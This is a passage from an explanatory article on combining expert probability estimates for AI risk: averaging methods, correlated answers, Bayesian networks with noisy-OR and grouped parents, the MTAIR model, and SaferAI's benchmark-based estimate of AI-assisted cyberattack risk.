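When answers are paired at random, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the average answers, here 50% × 50%. The spread of opinion makes most of the products small, but it doesn't lower their mean.

One reader argued that decisions should use the arithmetic mean. Suppose a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, so it is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%. That chance is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and anyone who took many such bets would make money. The geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to a probability of only 9%, which would favour refusing the bet. Bates replied that either average was defensible, and that his main point was the shape of the distribution, which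 can't be seen from a single figure. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining forecasters' opinions than for averaging over possible worlds, and his runs are a mixture of the two.

Random pairing is the more serious weakness because it loses the links between one person's answers, as pooling experts' inputs separately also does. Each respondent gave conditional probabilities assuming that the earlier steps had gone as they imagined. Bates admitted that his method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For instance, if the first AGI were a software copy of a human brain, it might be both easier to build and easier to align than other kinds. He tried to add such correlations but decided that the task needed a better statistician.

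Since the respondents answered questions about the whole chain, he could have multiplied each person's answers and looked at the spread of the 42 products. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, this raises the arithmetic mean, as it does in the table.

### Recording dependence in a network

A chain of steps shows only one route to the outcome. A Bayesian network is a diagram that can also show alternative routes and common causes. Each node is an uncertain event or condition, and an arrow between two nodes means that the probability of the second depends on the first. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' states.

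The five-step example can be drawn as a network with one parent, "the world is favourable", and an arrow from it to each step. The expert gives one probability for the parent and two for each step, or 11 in all. Without the network, describing every combination of five successes and failures would take 31 numbers. The expert can also use the network to update the forecast. If the first two steps succeed, the probability that the world is favourable rises from 50% to nearly 99%, and the probabilities of the other three steps rise too.

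The tables grow quickly, however. If every parent is a yes-or-no question, each extra parent doubles the number of probabilities to elicit:

| Parents of a node | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

With three possible states per parent instead of two, six parents would require 729 questions. Nobody can answer that many carefully, and many of the combinations would be strange, such as excellent algorithms and cheap robots during a world war with no new chip factories.

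Grouping a node's parents reduces the number of probabilities an expert must estimate. Suppose the large-scale use of AGI depends on algorithms, training data, chips, electricity, regulation and war. The modeller can combine these in pairs into three intermediate nodes, such as "enough computing capacity" for chips and electricity. Each intermediate node requires four probabilities and the final node requires eight, so the expert estimates 20 instead of 64. This works only if the expert can give a sensible probability for the outcome without knowing which member of a pair caused a problem.

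When several causes could each produce the outcome, the modeller can use a formula called a noisy-OR. The expert gives the chance that each cause would be enough if it were the only one present. If three research approaches each have a 30% chance of producing the algorithms for AGI, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 66%

Six causes then need six numbers instead of 64, plus one more if something not on the list could also produce the outcome. The formula assumes that the causes fail independently, so if a lack of computing power could make all three approaches fail, it needs its own node.

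A third shortcut is to ask the expert only for the best and worst cases and for how much each parent matters, then calculate the rest of the table with a formula. The facilitator should read a few of the calculated rows back to the expert, as with the ends of a fitted curve.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* shows how large such a structure can become. It includes several paths to high-level machine intelligence, ways progress might speed up afterwards, the effects of safety research and several ways of losing control. The project expanded Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main points of disagreement. A map like this can show which disagreements matter even before anyone supplies probabilities.

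### From benchmark results to the risk of an attack

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, recently used expert judgements and a Bayesian network to estimate how much language models increase the harm from cyberattacks. The model divides an attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. For each step, experts estimate the chance that a certain kind of attacker would succeed against a certain target with the help of an AI that can solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty. A new AI's benchmark results therefore indicate which probabilities to use. The network combines these probabilities with estimates of the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much damage a successful attack causes.

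In SaferAI's workshops, experts said that narrow questions were easier to think about, and groups agreed on them more easily. Estimating each factor separately also lets the researchers work out how much each one contributes to the total risk, which a single overall estimate would not. They can then see which safeguards would help most.

SaferAI hasn't shown that its final estimates are more accurate than those experts would give if asked for the total directly. Some older studies found that dividing a question into parts improves judgements, but SaferAI acknowledges that these findings may not apply to this kind of model. SaferAI is also unsure whether recombining the parts loses any accuracy gained by asking narrower questions.

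One critic thought it would work better to ask cybersecurity experts directly about the damage, especially if they knew more about the AI than its benchmark scores. He also wasn't impressed that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they agree on every one but disagree about the total, he argued, they must disagree about something the questions left out, and the modeller's choice of structure hides that disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts interpret even narrow questions differently, so they might picture quite different attacks when answering a broad one without anyone noticing.

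SaferAI thinks the benchmarks are probably the biggest weakness. The model relied on only two, and some experts said their benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they were judging. For example, the task might test whether an AI can find a flaw in a program when the attacker needs to trick an employee. SaferAI plans to add more realistic tests and evidence from actual incidents.

The model also treats its inputs as independent, though the critic pointed out that attackers would probably try more often if attacks became more profitable. Suppose attackers will make either 100 or 300 attempts a year, and either 1% or 3% of them will succeed, with each possibility equally likely. If the number of attempts and the success rate are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is four a year. If the higher number of attempts always comes with the higher success rate, it is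 five. Defenders may have the opposite effect by spending more on security as their losses grow.

SaferAI could represent such links with copulas, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link. It hasn't done so because it can't tell whether poor estimates would be better than none.
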